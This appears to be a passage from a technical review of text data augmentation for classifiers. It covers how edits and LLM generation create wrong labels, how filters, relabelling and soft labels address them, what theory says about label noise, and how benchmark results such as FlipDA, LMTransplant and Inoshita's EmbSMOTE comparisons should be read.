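A variant with a wrong label may only need a new label instead of being deleted. *FlipDA* compared deletion with correction on RTE, a small entailment dataset, using 32 seeds and variants from EDA. DeBERTa, a large pre-trained model, reached 82.0% accuracy without augmentation and 77.4% with EDA. Replacing the wrongly labelled variants with their seeds raised accuracy to 80.8%, and correcting their labels raised it to 83.4%. With another model, ALBERT, correction only recovered the accuracy lost to EDA. Labels are also unusually easy to correct in RTE, because a garbled sentence can be labelled "not entailment", while most datasets have no class for it.

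An LLM can do the correcting. Sahu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for deliberately borderline texts, for example 75% about age limits for opening an account and 25% about cash machines. One result was "Do I need to be over a certain age to use an ATM?", which belongs in the cash machine class. GPT-3.5 then relabelled every text, choosing from the five most similar classes. They trained BERT on the texts plus two real examples per class:

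| Task | Labels changed | Accuracy, old labels | Accuracy, new labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking intents | 33.9% | 74.2% | 80.1% |
| TREC question types | 33.8% | 63.3% | 73.7% |
| Subjective or objective | 42.0% | 77.3% | 91.7% |
| Complaints in tweets | 23.4% | 66.8% | 78.4% |

Relabelling requires one more LLM call per variant, and the classifier learns the judge's mistakes as well as its correct labels. On TREC, BERT reached 73.7%, just below the 74.4% that GPT-3.5 scored as a classifier. The procedure also assigns every text a class, even if none fits. GPT-3.5 sometimes answered that a sentence belonged to none of the classes, and the program then assigned the class whose name was closest to that answer.

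A cheaper option is to admit doubt in the label. Choi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *SoftEDA*, gave each EDA variant a soft label:

ŷ = (1 − α)y + α/N

Here N is the number of classes, and α is a smoothing value unrelated to EDA's α. With two classes and α = 0.2, smoothing labels a positive seed's variants 90% positive and 10% negative. This is the right label on average if EDA changes the true label of 10% of variants, but a variant with a harmless comma change gets the same label as one that lost a "not".

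In their main comparison, soft labels beat ordinary EDA on all seven tasks with all three classifiers, but these results use the best of five α values for each combination of task and classifier. With one α for all tasks, BERT's average accuracy was between 88.8% and 89.7%, compared with 89.0% for ordinary EDA and 89.1% without augmentation. So the benefit is small and depends on choosing α well.

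Weights change how much a variant counts in training, whereas soft labels change its target. Schindler and Ruz convert each text's closeness to real examples into a score from 0 to 1 and square it, so a text that scores 0.5 counts a quarter as much as a real example. This beat keeping or discarding texts by 0.22 points, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) trains a detector on texts with their given labels and with randomly flipped ones. It then uses the ordinary loss for examples that look clean and a loss less sensitive to wrong labels for suspicious ones, because even a powerful LLM can't relabel all the suspicious examples correctly.

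### Keeping variants whose label has changed

*FlipDA*'s automatic method uses a classifier to find variants whose labels have changed, and keeps some of them under their new labels instead of discarding them all. It trains the classifier on the seeds, then joins each seed to its label in a fill-in-the-blank pattern, hides some of the words, and has the language model T5 refill them. Some of the resulting variants keep the seed's label and others change it. For each seed and each other possible label, the method keeps the variant that the classifier assigns to that label most confidently, and gives it that label. It usually also keeps the most confident label-preserving variant, then retrains the classifier.

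In one RTE seed example, Vodafone's share of new subscribers in Japan "has dwindled", and the second sentence, about many new subscribers, did not follow from the first. T5 replaced "has dwindled" with "has increased", and the classifier correctly changed the pair's label to "entailment".

Averaged over eight language-understanding tasks with 32 seeds each, DeBERTa scored 77.4 without augmentation and 80.2 with FlipDA. EDA lowered the score to 75.1. On six of the tasks, adding only the label-changing examples raised the average from 74.7 to 76.7, adding only the label-preserving ones lowered it to 74.3, and adding both raised it to 78.6.

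### The circularity problem

A filter that uses a classifier trained on the seeds keeps variants that the classifier can already label correctly, so it can discard correctly labelled examples that would be useful for training. For example, if the seeds contain no ironic praise, the classifier will probably label "A triumph, if you enjoy waiting for buses" as positive, and the filter will discard it even though its label, "negative", may be correct.

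Texts that survive filtering can add little to training if the classifier already labels them confidently. In ordinary training, an example raises the score of its labelled class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier already gives that class. A text with p = 0.99 therefore raises the score one fiftieth as much as a text with p = 0.5. *FaithLens* (2025), which trains a detector for unsupported claims in LLM output, warns that filtering for correct labels can keep too many easy samples, so it adds a separate criterion for diversity.

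Anaby-Tavor and colleagues partly answer the objection. A text's label never depends on their filter alone, because GPT-2 has already generated the text for a particular class. They call this "double voting". GPT-2 also adds vocabulary and phrasing from its pre-training that the seeds lack, so a text that the classifier labels with high confidence can still contain something new.

In *FlipDA*, a filter that kept the best candidate from each seed scored 78.6 on average, compared with 77.0 for one that kept the most confident candidates overall. Ranking all candidates together lets a few easy seeds supply most of the variants, while selecting per seed also includes variants of the hard ones.

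Adding *FlipDA*'s classifier as a filter to other augmentation methods gave mixed results. EDA's average rose from 75.1 to 77.9, and GloVe replacement rose from 74.1 to 77.3. Of the six methods tested this way, only filtered EDA beat the 77.4 achieved without augmentation, so the filter mostly recovered performance that augmentation had lost. One version of back-translation fell from 76.4 to 75.9. *FlipDA* suggests that back-translated texts are less varied to begin with and that the filter reduces their variety further.

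Using an outside model as the judge avoids relying on the seeds. A confidence filter would tend to discard Sahu and colleagues' borderline texts, but with new labels those texts produced the best classifiers. Schindler and Ruz concede that using the same embedding model for filtering and classification could be circular, but report that three other embedding models gave results that agreed 90.5% of the time. Their filter also did slightly better than one based on a teacher model's predictions.

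An LLM used as an outside judge may, however, favour texts that sound like an LLM wrote them. A study can check for this by having people read some of the rejected variants as well as the accepted ones, as *PADMÉ* did. Its annotators also rated their certainty about each pair from 0 to 2, and the average rose by only 0.02 after filtering, so the filters there do not seem to have left only the easy examples.

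## How wrong labels from augmentation affect training

Filters and judges miss some wrong labels, so most augmented training sets contain a few. The damage depends on how many there are and which texts have them.

### The share of wrong labels

Suppose every seed has the right label and gets k variants, and the flip rate is r. Each seed then adds k + 1 texts to the training set, and on average kr of them have the wrong label:

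share of wrong labels = kr / (k + 1)

With 16 variants per seed and a flip rate r of 5%, the share of training examples with wrong labels is 0.8 / 17, or 4.7%. It would be 2.5% with one variant per seed and 4% with four, and it can never exceed r. After the first few variants, adding more barely raises this share, but the number of wrong labels keeps growing. If 500 seeds get 16 variants each, about 400 variants have wrong labels, almost as many as the real examples.

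Mislabelled seeds add to this. If a share e of the seeds have wrong labels in a two-class task, and edits flip good and bad seeds equally often, the share of variants with wrong labels is

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r

The first factor is 1 − r because an edit that flips the true class of a mislabelled text makes its label correct. With e = 3% and r = 5%, 7.7% of the variants and 7.4% of the whole training set have wrong labels.

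### Random noise and augmentation noise

Some label noise does surprisingly little harm. In a two-class task, let q be the share of texts like x whose correct label is "positive". If someone flips every label with the same probability ρ, whatever the text, the share labelled "positive" becomes

q′ = q(1 − ρ) + (1 − q)ρ,  so  q′ − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(q − ½)

If ρ is below 0.5, q′ is on the same side of 0.5 as q, so the majority label stays the same for every kind of text. A classifier trained on unlimited noisy data would then make the same decisions as one trained on clean data. This is why classical methods for learning from noisy labels need a noise rate below 0.5.

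Wrong labels still hurt training when data is limited, because a noise rate of ρ multiplies the majority label's lead by 1 − 2ρ. The number of examples needed to detect that lead grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.2 times as many at 5% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

Augmentation meets neither of the conditions that limit the harm from random label noise. First, its errors are mostly in one direction. Deleting "not" from "not good" gives a positive text labelled "negative", but deletion seldom produces the opposite error. If a share ρ of the positive labels turn negative and no negative labels turn positive, the probability of a positive label falls from q to q′ = q(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.3, the majority label is still "positive" only if q was above 0.71, so the classifier will label many borderline texts negative.

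Second, the errors cluster around particular words. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites a survey that separates label noise whose rate is the same for all texts, or all texts in a class, from noise whose rate depends on the text. Augmentation mostly produces the text-dependent kind, so the error rate can be low overall but high among the texts that matter.

### "Good" and "not good"

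Suppose a dataset has 20 positive reviews that say "good" and 180 negative ones that say "not good", and no other word bears on the verdict. A program makes 16 variants of each by deleting every word with probability p. A negative review becomes a bare "good" if it loses "not" and keeps "good", which happens with probability p(1 − p). The expected numbers of texts with a bare "good" are:

- labelled "negative": 180 × 16 × p(1 − p)
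- labelled "positive": 20 + 20 × 16 × (1 − p)

| Deletion probability p | Bare "good", labelled "positive" | Bare "good", labelled "negative" | Share labelled "negative" | Wrong labels in the whole set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 324 | 137 | 30% | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 308 | 259 | 46% | 7.6% |
| 0.2 | 276 | 461 | 63% | 13.6% |

At p = 0.05, most texts with a bare "good" still have the right label, so the classifier should still get them right, but with less confidence. At p = 0.2, most of these texts have the wrong label, and the classifier learns that "good" is negative, even though fewer than 14% of all labels are wrong.

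The majority flips at about p = 0.12. With very many variants the seeds hardly matter, and the comparison reduces to 180p against 20, so the majority flips when p exceeds 1/9, the ratio of positive to negative reviews. If the two classes were the same size, the wrong labels would never outnumber the right ones. The wrong labels therefore harm the rare class, which is often the reason for augmenting. Augmenting only the 20 positive reviews would avoid this problem, because none of their variants would be labelled "negative".

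Accuracy can hide the failure, because a classifier that labels everything negative is 90% accurate on test data with the same mix but has a macro F1 of only 0.47.

EDA's recommended settings are milder than this example, since only about four of the 16 variants come from deletion. If the other 12 leave both words in place, about 9% of the texts with a bare "good" are labelled "negative" at p = 0.05. Real reviews, especially long ones, also tend to contain other clues to their sentiment.

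Early stopping, a common remedy for noisy labels, would not help in the worst case. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* describes earlier work showing that neural networks learn clean patterns before they memorise wrong labels, which is a reason to stop early. But at p = 0.2, "good" with a negative label is the more common pattern, so the network would probably learn it first.

### Theories in which the label survives

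Deleting "not" can move a text to another class, which violates Ratner and colleagues' weaker assumption that an edit may turn a text into nonsense but won't change its class. Nonsense with a wrong label harms the classifier fairly little, because real test data doesn't contain it.

Their method depends on this assumption. One network generates sequences of edits, and a second is trained to distinguish the edited examples from real, unlabelled ones. The first is trained to produce edits that the second can't detect, with an extra term that discourages sequences that cancel out, such as rotating an image left and then right. The method can learn to avoid garbled text, but because no step uses the labels, it can't detect natural-sounding text that no longer matches its label. A fluency filter has the same limitation.

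Evidence for the assumption comes from a search for the edits that would best turn images of one class into another. The edited images rarely resembled the target class. On film reviews, the same search could often succeed by deleting one word.

Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, go further and assume that edits never change the correct label, so any harm they find cannot come from wrong labels. They ask how many examples a learner needs to reach a low error rate with high probability. That number usually depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. A more flexible set of classifiers has a higher VC dimension and needs more examples.

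Augmentation lowers the number of training examples needed by treating an input and all its variants as one group. If 100 upright images can each appear in four rotations, and the available classifiers can label all 400 versions independently, the VC dimension is 400. It falls to 100 when only one version of each image counts. If some available classifier labels both the originals and the variants correctly, the number of examples needed with augmentation depends on the smaller figure.

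Augmentation still isn't always the best method in this setting, because it uses only the variants of training examples. The optimal algorithm also uses the variants of the input it is classifying.

Augmentation that preserves labels can still make learning harder if the available classifiers are right on real data but wrong on some variants. Shao and colleagues give an example in which land birds are photographed on land, water birds are photographed on water, and the classifiers can look only at the background. One or two photographs are enough to learn the right rule. Swapping the background preserves the label, since a duck on grass is still a duck, but the augmented set then contains every bird on both backgrounds. A learner that can't distinguish originals from variants therefore can't learn which background goes with which bird. They prove that in such cases the number of examples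 needed can grow without limit, even though the original problem stays easy.

A text version would be a dataset in which all reviews of one phone are positive and all reviews of another are negative, augmented by a program that swaps the phones' names. A classifier that relied only on the names would be perfect before augmentation and useless after it, even though the flip rate is zero. This case is extreme, because most text classifiers can use other words, but it shows that preserving labels doesn't guarantee a benefit. Shao and colleagues also prove that the best algorithms in this setting must know which examples are originals, so it is worth marking the variants in a training file.

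### When real data beats variants

Xu, Noy and colleagues (2020), in *WeMix*, allow the labels to be wrong. They define the data bias δ as the largest distance between the label that an input has in the original data and the label it has in the augmented data. Labels here are lists of class probabilities, such as (1, 0) for "positive". The resulting bounds on the excess loss, meaning the loss above the lowest possible, are roughly:

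- training on augmented data: δ² / μ
- training on n original examples: L log(n) / (nμ²)

L and μ are constants that describe how smooth the loss is and how steeply it rises away from its minimum. The second bound shrinks as n grows, but adding more variants doesn't shrink the first. The original data has the better bound once δ² exceeds about (L/μ) × log(n)/n. Going from 500 to 5,000 real examples lowers that threshold about sevenfold, so a smaller bias is enough to make the original data's bound better.

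These are upper bounds with unknown constants, so they can't give a cut-off for a real dataset. δ is also a crude measure for copied labels. The distance between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is √2, so δ is √2 whether one label is flipped or 40% of them are. δ is more useful for Mixup, where labels can be slightly wrong.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose AugDrop, which trains first on the augmented data and then only on the originals. In the "good" example, the second stage would contain 20 bare "good" reviews, all labelled "positive", which could correct what the model wrongly learned in the first stage.

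Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, bound the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the augmented training data. Their bound adds three terms:

- **Distribution shift:** how far the augmented data differs from the original data.
- **Dependence on the seeds:** how much the trained model depends on the particular examples in the training set.
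- **Dependence on the edits:** how much it depends on which random edits the program happened to make.

Stronger edits increase the first term, the shift term, and reduce the second. The paper works this out for a simple problem, estimating an average from numbers with variance s² after adding random noise with variance t². In one dimension, the shift term is about 0.07 when t² is a tenth of s², 0.44 when the two are equal and 0.90 when t² is four times s², each multiplied by a constant for how widely the loss varies. The second term falls towards zero as the noise grows, so the best strength lies somewhere between no edits and very strong ones.

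The shift term doesn't distinguish edits that make a label wrong from edits that damage the text but leave its label correct. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here compares how probable each original labelled text is before and after editing. The term depends on how much probability those texts lose, not on which texts gain it. In the "good" example, deleting "not" from a negative review increases the term by the same amount as deleting "good", although only the first deletion produces a positive text with a negative label.

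A small gap also doesn't guarantee a good classifier, because a model can do equally badly on its training data and on new data.

### The October 2026 analysis of augmentation under label noise

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, study what happens when a program edits the inputs of a dataset that already contains wrong labels. They argue that augmentation amplifies uncertainty, that its risks may outweigh its benefits when labels are noisy, and that nobody should use it on noisy data when the test data comes from a different source.

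Their main argument compares how much noise training can tolerate. For an acceptable error ε, the limits on the noise rate η are:

without augmentation: η < ε / (σΔy)

with augmentation: η < (ε − σΔx) / (σΔy)

σ measures how sharply the loss changes with the prediction, Δy is the average size of the label errors, and Δx is the average distance between an input and its variant. Since Δx is positive for any real edit, augmentation always lowers the limit. The bounds on the difference between training error and true error gain extra terms in the same way.

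A looser bound on error does not show that accuracy falls. If one error rate is at most 10% and another is at most 20%, either could be higher. Zheng and Teng acknowledge that their final bounds don't show which risk is larger, but they still conclude that the risk of augmentation exceeds its benefits.

Another problem is that the extra term grows with the distance between a text and its variant, whether or not the correct label has changed, and it remains even when η = 0. Inserting random commas therefore weakens the guarantee even when every label is correct, yet Karimi and colleagues improved accuracy by inserting punctuation.

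The analysis leaves out one of the main ways augmentation could help, which is by adding training examples. It assumes that each variant replaces its seed during training, so the number of examples stays at n however many variants the program makes. Most text augmentation instead creates the variants beforehand and adds them to the seeds. Zheng and Teng exclude this case because the examples are not independent of one another, but the added variants can still stabilise training.

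Zheng and Teng also give conditions for checking whether augmentation increases the damage from wrong labels. One of these conditions can never hold. It requires the difference between two average distances to be at least 2v plus two nonnegative terms, where classifier outputs range from 0 to v. Each distance is at most v, so their difference is also at most v.

Zheng and Teng ran no experiments and rely on image experiments that Pereira and colleagues published in 2022. According to Zheng and Teng, augmentation helped substantially in those experiments under symmetric and asymmetric noise, even when 80% of the labels were wrong. Under semantic noise, where errors depend on the content of the example, it helped little and sometimes hurt. They find the 80% result surprising because learning generally requires less than 50% noise, but that limit applies to two classes. With ten classes and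 80% symmetric noise, 20% of the examples in a class still have the correct label, and only about 9% have any given wrong one. The weak results under semantic noise are more relevant here, since wrong labels from text augmentation also depend on content.

### Why imperfect variants can still help

Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, offer an explanation for the benefit. They study classifiers that compute a score by multiplying an input's features by a list of weights w. For small edits, training on all the variants of a seed is approximately the same as minimising

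loss at the variants' average features + ½ · l″ · (variance of the score across variants)

The second part penalises classifiers whose score changes a lot when the text changes a little. The factor l″ is the curvature of the loss, which doesn't depend on the label for the two most common losses, so the penalty doesn't either. With those losses, a wrong label corrupts only the first part, and the second still acts as a regulariser, making overfitting harder.

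With random deletion, the penalty has a simple form if the classifier scores a text by adding up a weight for each word. Deleting words with probability p makes the variance of the score p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared weights of the words in the text. A score of 4 from a single word gives a sum of 16, while the same score spread evenly over four words gives a sum of 4. Training on deletion variants therefore pushes the classifier to use several clues instead of one. This helps on long reviews with many clues and might explain part of EDA's gains on small datasets.

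The same penalty is harmful when one word decides the label. To tell "good" from "not good", the classifier needs a large negative weight on "not", and the penalty discourages that weight even if all the wrong labels have been corrected.

The penalty can also reduce another kind of variance, which is how much the finished classifier would change if it were trained on a different sample of texts. With 20 positive reviews, a few accidental words can easily change the classifier. Wrong labels cause a consistent error, or bias, that adding more variants doesn't remove. Augmentation helps when the fall in variance outweighs the added bias, which is most likely when there is little real data. This doesn't always hold. In Wang's question-matching results, random edits hurt on small training sets and helped on large ones.

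### Wrong labels when fine-tuning LLMs

Qwen2's drop in accuracy at 40% noise, mentioned earlier, is one of several results in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*. The paper covers three models: GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Qwen2 with 0.5 billion and Llama 2 with 7 billion. On a task with positive and negative reviews, the researchers flipped labels in both directions and tested on clean data. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

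| Labels flipped | GPT-2 | Qwen2 | Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.3 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| 20% | 90.7 | 90.7 | 91.6 |
| 30% | 88.8 | 81.6 | 95.1 |
| 40% | 75.5 | 57.7 | 85.1 |

Flipping a fifth of the labels lowered scores by 0.6 to 3.7 points, so balanced noise of around 5% would probably have very little effect. At 40%, scores fell sharply even though the majority label was still correct. Fine-tuning on these labels lowered Qwen2's score from 70.0% to 57.7%. A model that had learned to reproduce the noise, giving the wrong answer about 40% of the time, would score close to that.

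The differences of a few points are unreliable. Llama 2 did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, and the researchers repeated its sentiment training with other random seeds only at 40%. In question answering, where they swapped correct answers for answers to other questions, Llama 2's F1 score was 85.7 without noise, 79.0 at 20% noise, 52.2 at 30% and 73.9 at 40%. The recovery at 40% is hard to explain except as instability between runs.

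Small grammar mistakes and typing errors in the input did equally little harm to sentiment accuracy, and both sometimes raised it slightly. These edits are similar to augmentation that almost never changes the correct label.

In the paper's own test on GPT-2 with 40% label noise, full fine-tuning reached 75.5% and LoRA 73.9%, so updating fewer parameters didn't protect the model. Earlier work cited in the paper had found that methods like LoRA, which train only a small set of added parameters, resisted label noise better than full fine-tuning.

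The sentiment experiment gave every review the same chance of having its label flipped, which is the mildest kind of label noise. The paper cites a 2022 study which found that BERT was robust to artificial label noise but did substantially worse with realistic noise that depended on the text. Augmentation noise is closer to the realistic kind, so the same number of flipped variants would probably do more harm than the table shows.

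Methods that repair noisy labels during training can recover some of the loss. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* cites SiDyP, which revises each label using the labels of nearby texts in an embedding space and raised a BERT classifier's score by about 7 points on average. Another method, for named entity recognition, treats missed names differently from names with the wrong type and gained 0.8 to 2.0 points at noise rates of 15% to 40%. Using neighbours works best when errors are scattered. If deletion has turned many "not good" reviews into "good", the nearest neighbours of each wrong label may well be other variants with the same wrong label.

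## Whether augmentation improves generalisation

A classifier generalises if it does well on texts that were not in its training data. Researchers test whether augmentation helps by training the same classifier with and without variants and scoring both on a held-out test set. Published results range from no gain to a gain of about 15 points. Much of that range seems to come from how many seed texts the researchers started with and how long they trained the classifier that got no variants.

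### 267,300 training runs

In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky compared LLM-based augmentation with older methods on six English datasets of news topics, sentiment and intents. They drew between 5 and 100 seeds per label and made up to 15 variants of each seed by paraphrasing, inserting words or swapping words. The older methods were back-translation for paraphrasing and BERT for the other two techniques, and the LLMs were GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They then trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) on the results, updating all the parameters in half of the set-ups and using QLoRA, a low-memory form of LoRA, in the rest. They ran each set-up ten times on each of three random draws of seeds, for 267,300 runs in total.

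In a manual check of a tenth of the variants, all of the LLM paraphrases were valid, as were 98–99% of back-translations and 95–97% of the texts with words inserted or swapped by BERT or an LLM. Most of the invalid texts contained a wrong name, which would rarely change a sentiment label.

Paraphrasing was the best LLM technique and insertion with BERT the best older one, so they compared those two with a separate significance test for every dataset, classifier, number of seeds and draw. Added up over datasets and classifiers, the results were:

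| Training method | LLM paraphrase better | No significant difference | BERT insertion better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All parameters | 242 (35%) | 399 (58%) | 43 (6%) |
| QLoRA | 219 (32%) | 275 (40%) | 190 (28%) |

These totals use half the published number of ties, because the published count seems to include each tie twice. AG News had 42 tests (seven seed counts, three draws and two LLMs), and the published figures add up to 42 only if the ties are halved. The same is true of the other five datasets. With this correction, the two methods tied in just under half of all tests, rather than in most of them.

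LLM paraphrases had a larger lead when there were fewer seeds. With full training, where they were ahead, accuracy was 2–11% higher in relative terms with 5 to 20 seeds per label and 0.5–4% higher with 30 or more. With QLoRA, the ranges were 3–17% and 1.5–6%. Generating 15 variants of each of 100 seeds per label cost about $5 with an LLM and $0.30 with BERT, so Cegin and colleagues recommend LLMs only for the smallest datasets. RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier in about 80% of cases, gained the least from switching to LLM paraphrases.

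It seems likely that the lead shrank because a larger set of real texts already contains the varied wording that the paraphrases were supplying. Validity can't explain the change, because nothing suggests that the paraphrases became less valid as the number of seeds grew.

The researchers compared two kinds of augmentation with each other, which shows little about how much either improves on training with the seeds alone. For each combination, they also kept whichever number of variants per seed gave the highest accuracy, which would overstate the benefit of augmentation if it were compared with no augmentation.

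### Ten seeds per class

The gains in *Transplant Then Regenerate* look much larger. Its method, LMTransplant, replaces each seed with a text written to fit an invented context. The researchers used ten seeds per class and three variants per seed, with DeepSeek-V3 writing the LLM variants, and trained ModernBERT, a recent model of the BERT type. Average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent, was:

| Training data | Film reviews (SST-2) | Question types (TREC) | Voice-assistant requests (SNIPS) |
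| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeds only | 52.3 | 50.8 | 78.1 |
| With EDA | 56.8 | 53.5 | 81.9 |
| With back-translation | 60.1 | 56.5 | 81.2 |
| With LLM rephrasing (AugGPT) | 61.1 | 58.9 | 82.7 |
| With LMTransplant | 67.1 | 60.9 | 84.1 |
| With more real examples | 65.4 | 74.3 | 88.2 |

On film reviews, LMTransplant did better than extra real data by 1.7 points. The standard deviations between runs were 6.9 and 5.5 points, so the difference has a standard error of about 2.8. Real examples were clearly better on the other two tasks, by 13 points on TREC. An LLM's training data includes many film reviews, possibly including the SST-2 test set, but probably much less about how TREC's annotators distinguished "Entity" from "Description". Cegin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out test data leaking into the LLM's training data for their datasets either.

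The score of 52.3% without augmentation is also suspiciously low, since guessing gets about 50%. With batches of eight texts and eight passes over the data, a classifier trained on 20 seed texts gets 24 updates, while one trained on 20 seeds and 60 variants gets 80. The extra updates could account for all of EDA's 4.5-point gain, but not for LMTransplant's 10-point lead over EDA, because both methods had the same number of texts.

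### Rare classes and 5,000 texts

Both of those tests used equal numbers of seeds from each class. Inoshita instead took 5,000 training texts from each of seven datasets and kept their natural imbalance. In the 28-label version of GoEmotions (emotions in Reddit comments), the largest class had 528 times as many texts as the smallest, and the rarest classes had as few as three texts. Each of 11 methods roughly doubled the training set. Inoshita then trained DistilBERT on it for three passes, with five runs per combination.

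The method that did best on the most imbalanced data was EmbSMOTE, which works as follows:

1. It turns each text of a rare class into a vector with a sentence encoder.
2. It picks a point between that vector and the vector of another text in the same class.
3. It finds the real training text of that class nearest to the point and adds it to the training set again.

So EmbSMOTE writes nothing new, and every text it adds has the label that a person gave it. Macro F1 for some of the methods was:

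| Method | Film reviews, 2 classes | 6 emotions | 13 emotions | 28 emotions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No augmentation | 0.874 | 0.801 | 0.460 | 0.182 |
| EDA | 0.877 | 0.861 | 0.590 | 0.277 |
| AEDA (punctuation only) | 0.871 | 0.869 | 0.596 | 0.284 |
| EmbSMOTE (real texts again) | 0.872 | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.292 |
| LLM paraphrase | 0.879 | 0.823 | 0.557 | 0.237 |
| LLM rephrasing (AugGPT) | 0.874 | 0.827 | 0.540 | 0.257 |
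| LLM text for a class name | 0.872 | 0.832 | 0.522 | 0.232 |

On the balanced datasets, augmentation made little difference, whichever method was used. On the imbalanced emotion data, every method helped, but the LLM methods helped less than the others. With 28 emotion classes, all methods did about equally well on those with at least 250 texts. Among the smallest classes, six had an F1 of zero in every run with EDA, AEDA, back-translation, EmbSMOTE and generation from a class name. The methods differed mainly on classes with 20 to 250 texts.

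Other work on imbalanced data has found the opposite order among the LLM methods. *Label-Aware Pseudo-Training Sample Generation for Text Classification* (Yousefi Jordehi, Mirroshandel and Rambow, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which new ChatGPT texts often worked better than rewrites of existing ones, especially in technical fields. Rewriting tended to replace specialist terms with general ones. Reddit comments have few specialist terms, which may be why paraphrases did relatively well in Inoshita's tests.

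Inoshita also repeated the 13-emotion test with fewer training texts. CIEGAD, the cluster-based LLM method, was slightly ahead of EmbSMOTE at 500 texts (0.079 against 0.074) and 1,000 texts (0.200 against 0.184), and behind at 2,000 and 5,000. That fits the finding that LLMs help most when data is scarce, but the leads are smaller than the variation between runs. The scores at 500 texts are also too low to mean much, since a classifier that was perfect on one emotion and scored zero on the other twelve would get 0.077.

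### Class fidelity as an explanation

Inoshita argues that keeping texts inside their class matters more than making them diverse. Retrieval returns real members of the class, whereas an LLM sometimes writes a text that belongs to another class, and the wrong label misleads the classifier. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test it, because Inoshita didn't measure how many of the LLM's texts had the right label. That would have required relabelling a sample or checking the whole set with a judge or separate classifier.

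Inoshita correlated other properties of the augmented sets with macro F1. The share of unique texts was almost unrelated to macro F1 (r = −0.17). Vocabulary variety had a moderate positive correlation with it (r = +0.51), which is evidence in favour of one kind of diversity. Average text length had a negative correlation (r = −0.34). Texts that the LLM wrote for a class name were about two to four times as long as the originals, so the LLM methods could have scored lower because of an unfamiliar style, even if every label was correct.

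In the paper's maps of sentence vectors for the emotion datasets, the texts from two LLM methods form clusters away from the real ones, whereas those from EmbSMOTE and AEDA overlap with them. This leaves the same two possibilities open, because a text can be far from the training data either because it has the wrong label or because it is correctly labelled but unlike what Reddit users would write.

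*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), which trained classifiers on labels from an LLM, gives better evidence that wrong labels can hurt rare classes. On product categories, a classifier trained on a 3-billion-parameter model's labels reached 66.1% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for one trained on human labels. On two other datasets the damage was mainly in the rare classes, whereas Inoshita's gap is in the middle classes.

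When Inoshita replaced Llama 3.1 with Qwen3, a newer model of the same small size, CIEGAD's macro F1 on 28 emotions rose from 0.229 to 0.281. That closed about 80% of the gap to EmbSMOTE, and the remaining difference was not significant. On 13 emotions it rose only from 0.521 to 0.545, against 0.597 for EmbSMOTE. Inoshita concludes that CIEGAD's weakness is that it generates text first and checks it afterwards, but the 28-emotion result suggests that the choice of LLM matters a good deal too.

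The prompts may have put the LLMs at a disadvantage outside the emotion data. The only prompt Inoshita gives for writing a text from a class name is for a text that expresses "the emotion" with that name, with no version for news topics or question types. If the program used this prompt for TREC, Llama had to write a question expressing the emotion "Numeric".

The significance tests also need careful reading, because Inoshita describes them in one place as corrected for multiple comparisons and elsewhere as uncorrected across datasets. The appendix gives raw p-values, each with a threshold of 0.05. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides that threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0007 for the 76 comparisons against EmbSMOTE.

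Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the LLM methods' only two significant wins over EmbSMOTE, on film reviews (p = 0.030) and encyclopaedia topics (p = 0.008). Those wins contradict the abstract's claim that every LLM method is equal or inferior to EmbSMOTE. The correction would also remove the losses of EDA and back-translation on 28 emotions. At least nine of the LLM methods' twelve losses on 6 and 13 emotions would survive, so the main result is solid there. The gap on 28 emotions gets most of the attention, but only one of the LLM methods' six losses there would certainly survive.

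### Copying the seeds

Only about 60% of the texts that EmbSMOTE added were unique, and all of them were already in the training set. EmbSMOTE is therefore close to plain duplication, which Inoshita did not include as a control. Duplication adds no information, but it can give the rare classes more weight, and it gives the classifier more updates. With batches of 32 and three passes over the training data, Inoshita's classifier got 471 updates without augmentation and 939 with it.

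Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, tested this directly on five balanced datasets. Before adding any variants, they tuned BERT's learning rate and let training continue until 50 passes had gone by without improvement, where earlier studies had stopped after 3 to 20. They also added a method called Copy, which only repeats the seeds. These are average scores over the five datasets and 15 runs, using accuracy for two-class tasks and macro F1 for the rest:

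| Training data | 10 seeds in total | 20 seeds in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeds only | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| With copies of the seeds | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| With EDA | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| With back-translation | 48.8 | 57.4 |
| With GPT-3.5 paraphrases | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| With new GPT-3.5 texts, no examples in the prompt | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| With new GPT-3.5 texts, three examples in the prompt | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| With more real examples | 66.1 | 70.7 |

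Once the seeds-only classifier was properly trained, word edits, back-translation and even LLM paraphrases helped no more than copies did. Entirely new texts from GPT-3.5 did help, though less than real ones. Individual scores in the full results are less reliable than the averages. For example, the film-review score with three-example prompts fell from 87.7 to 76.1 when the number of seeds doubled.

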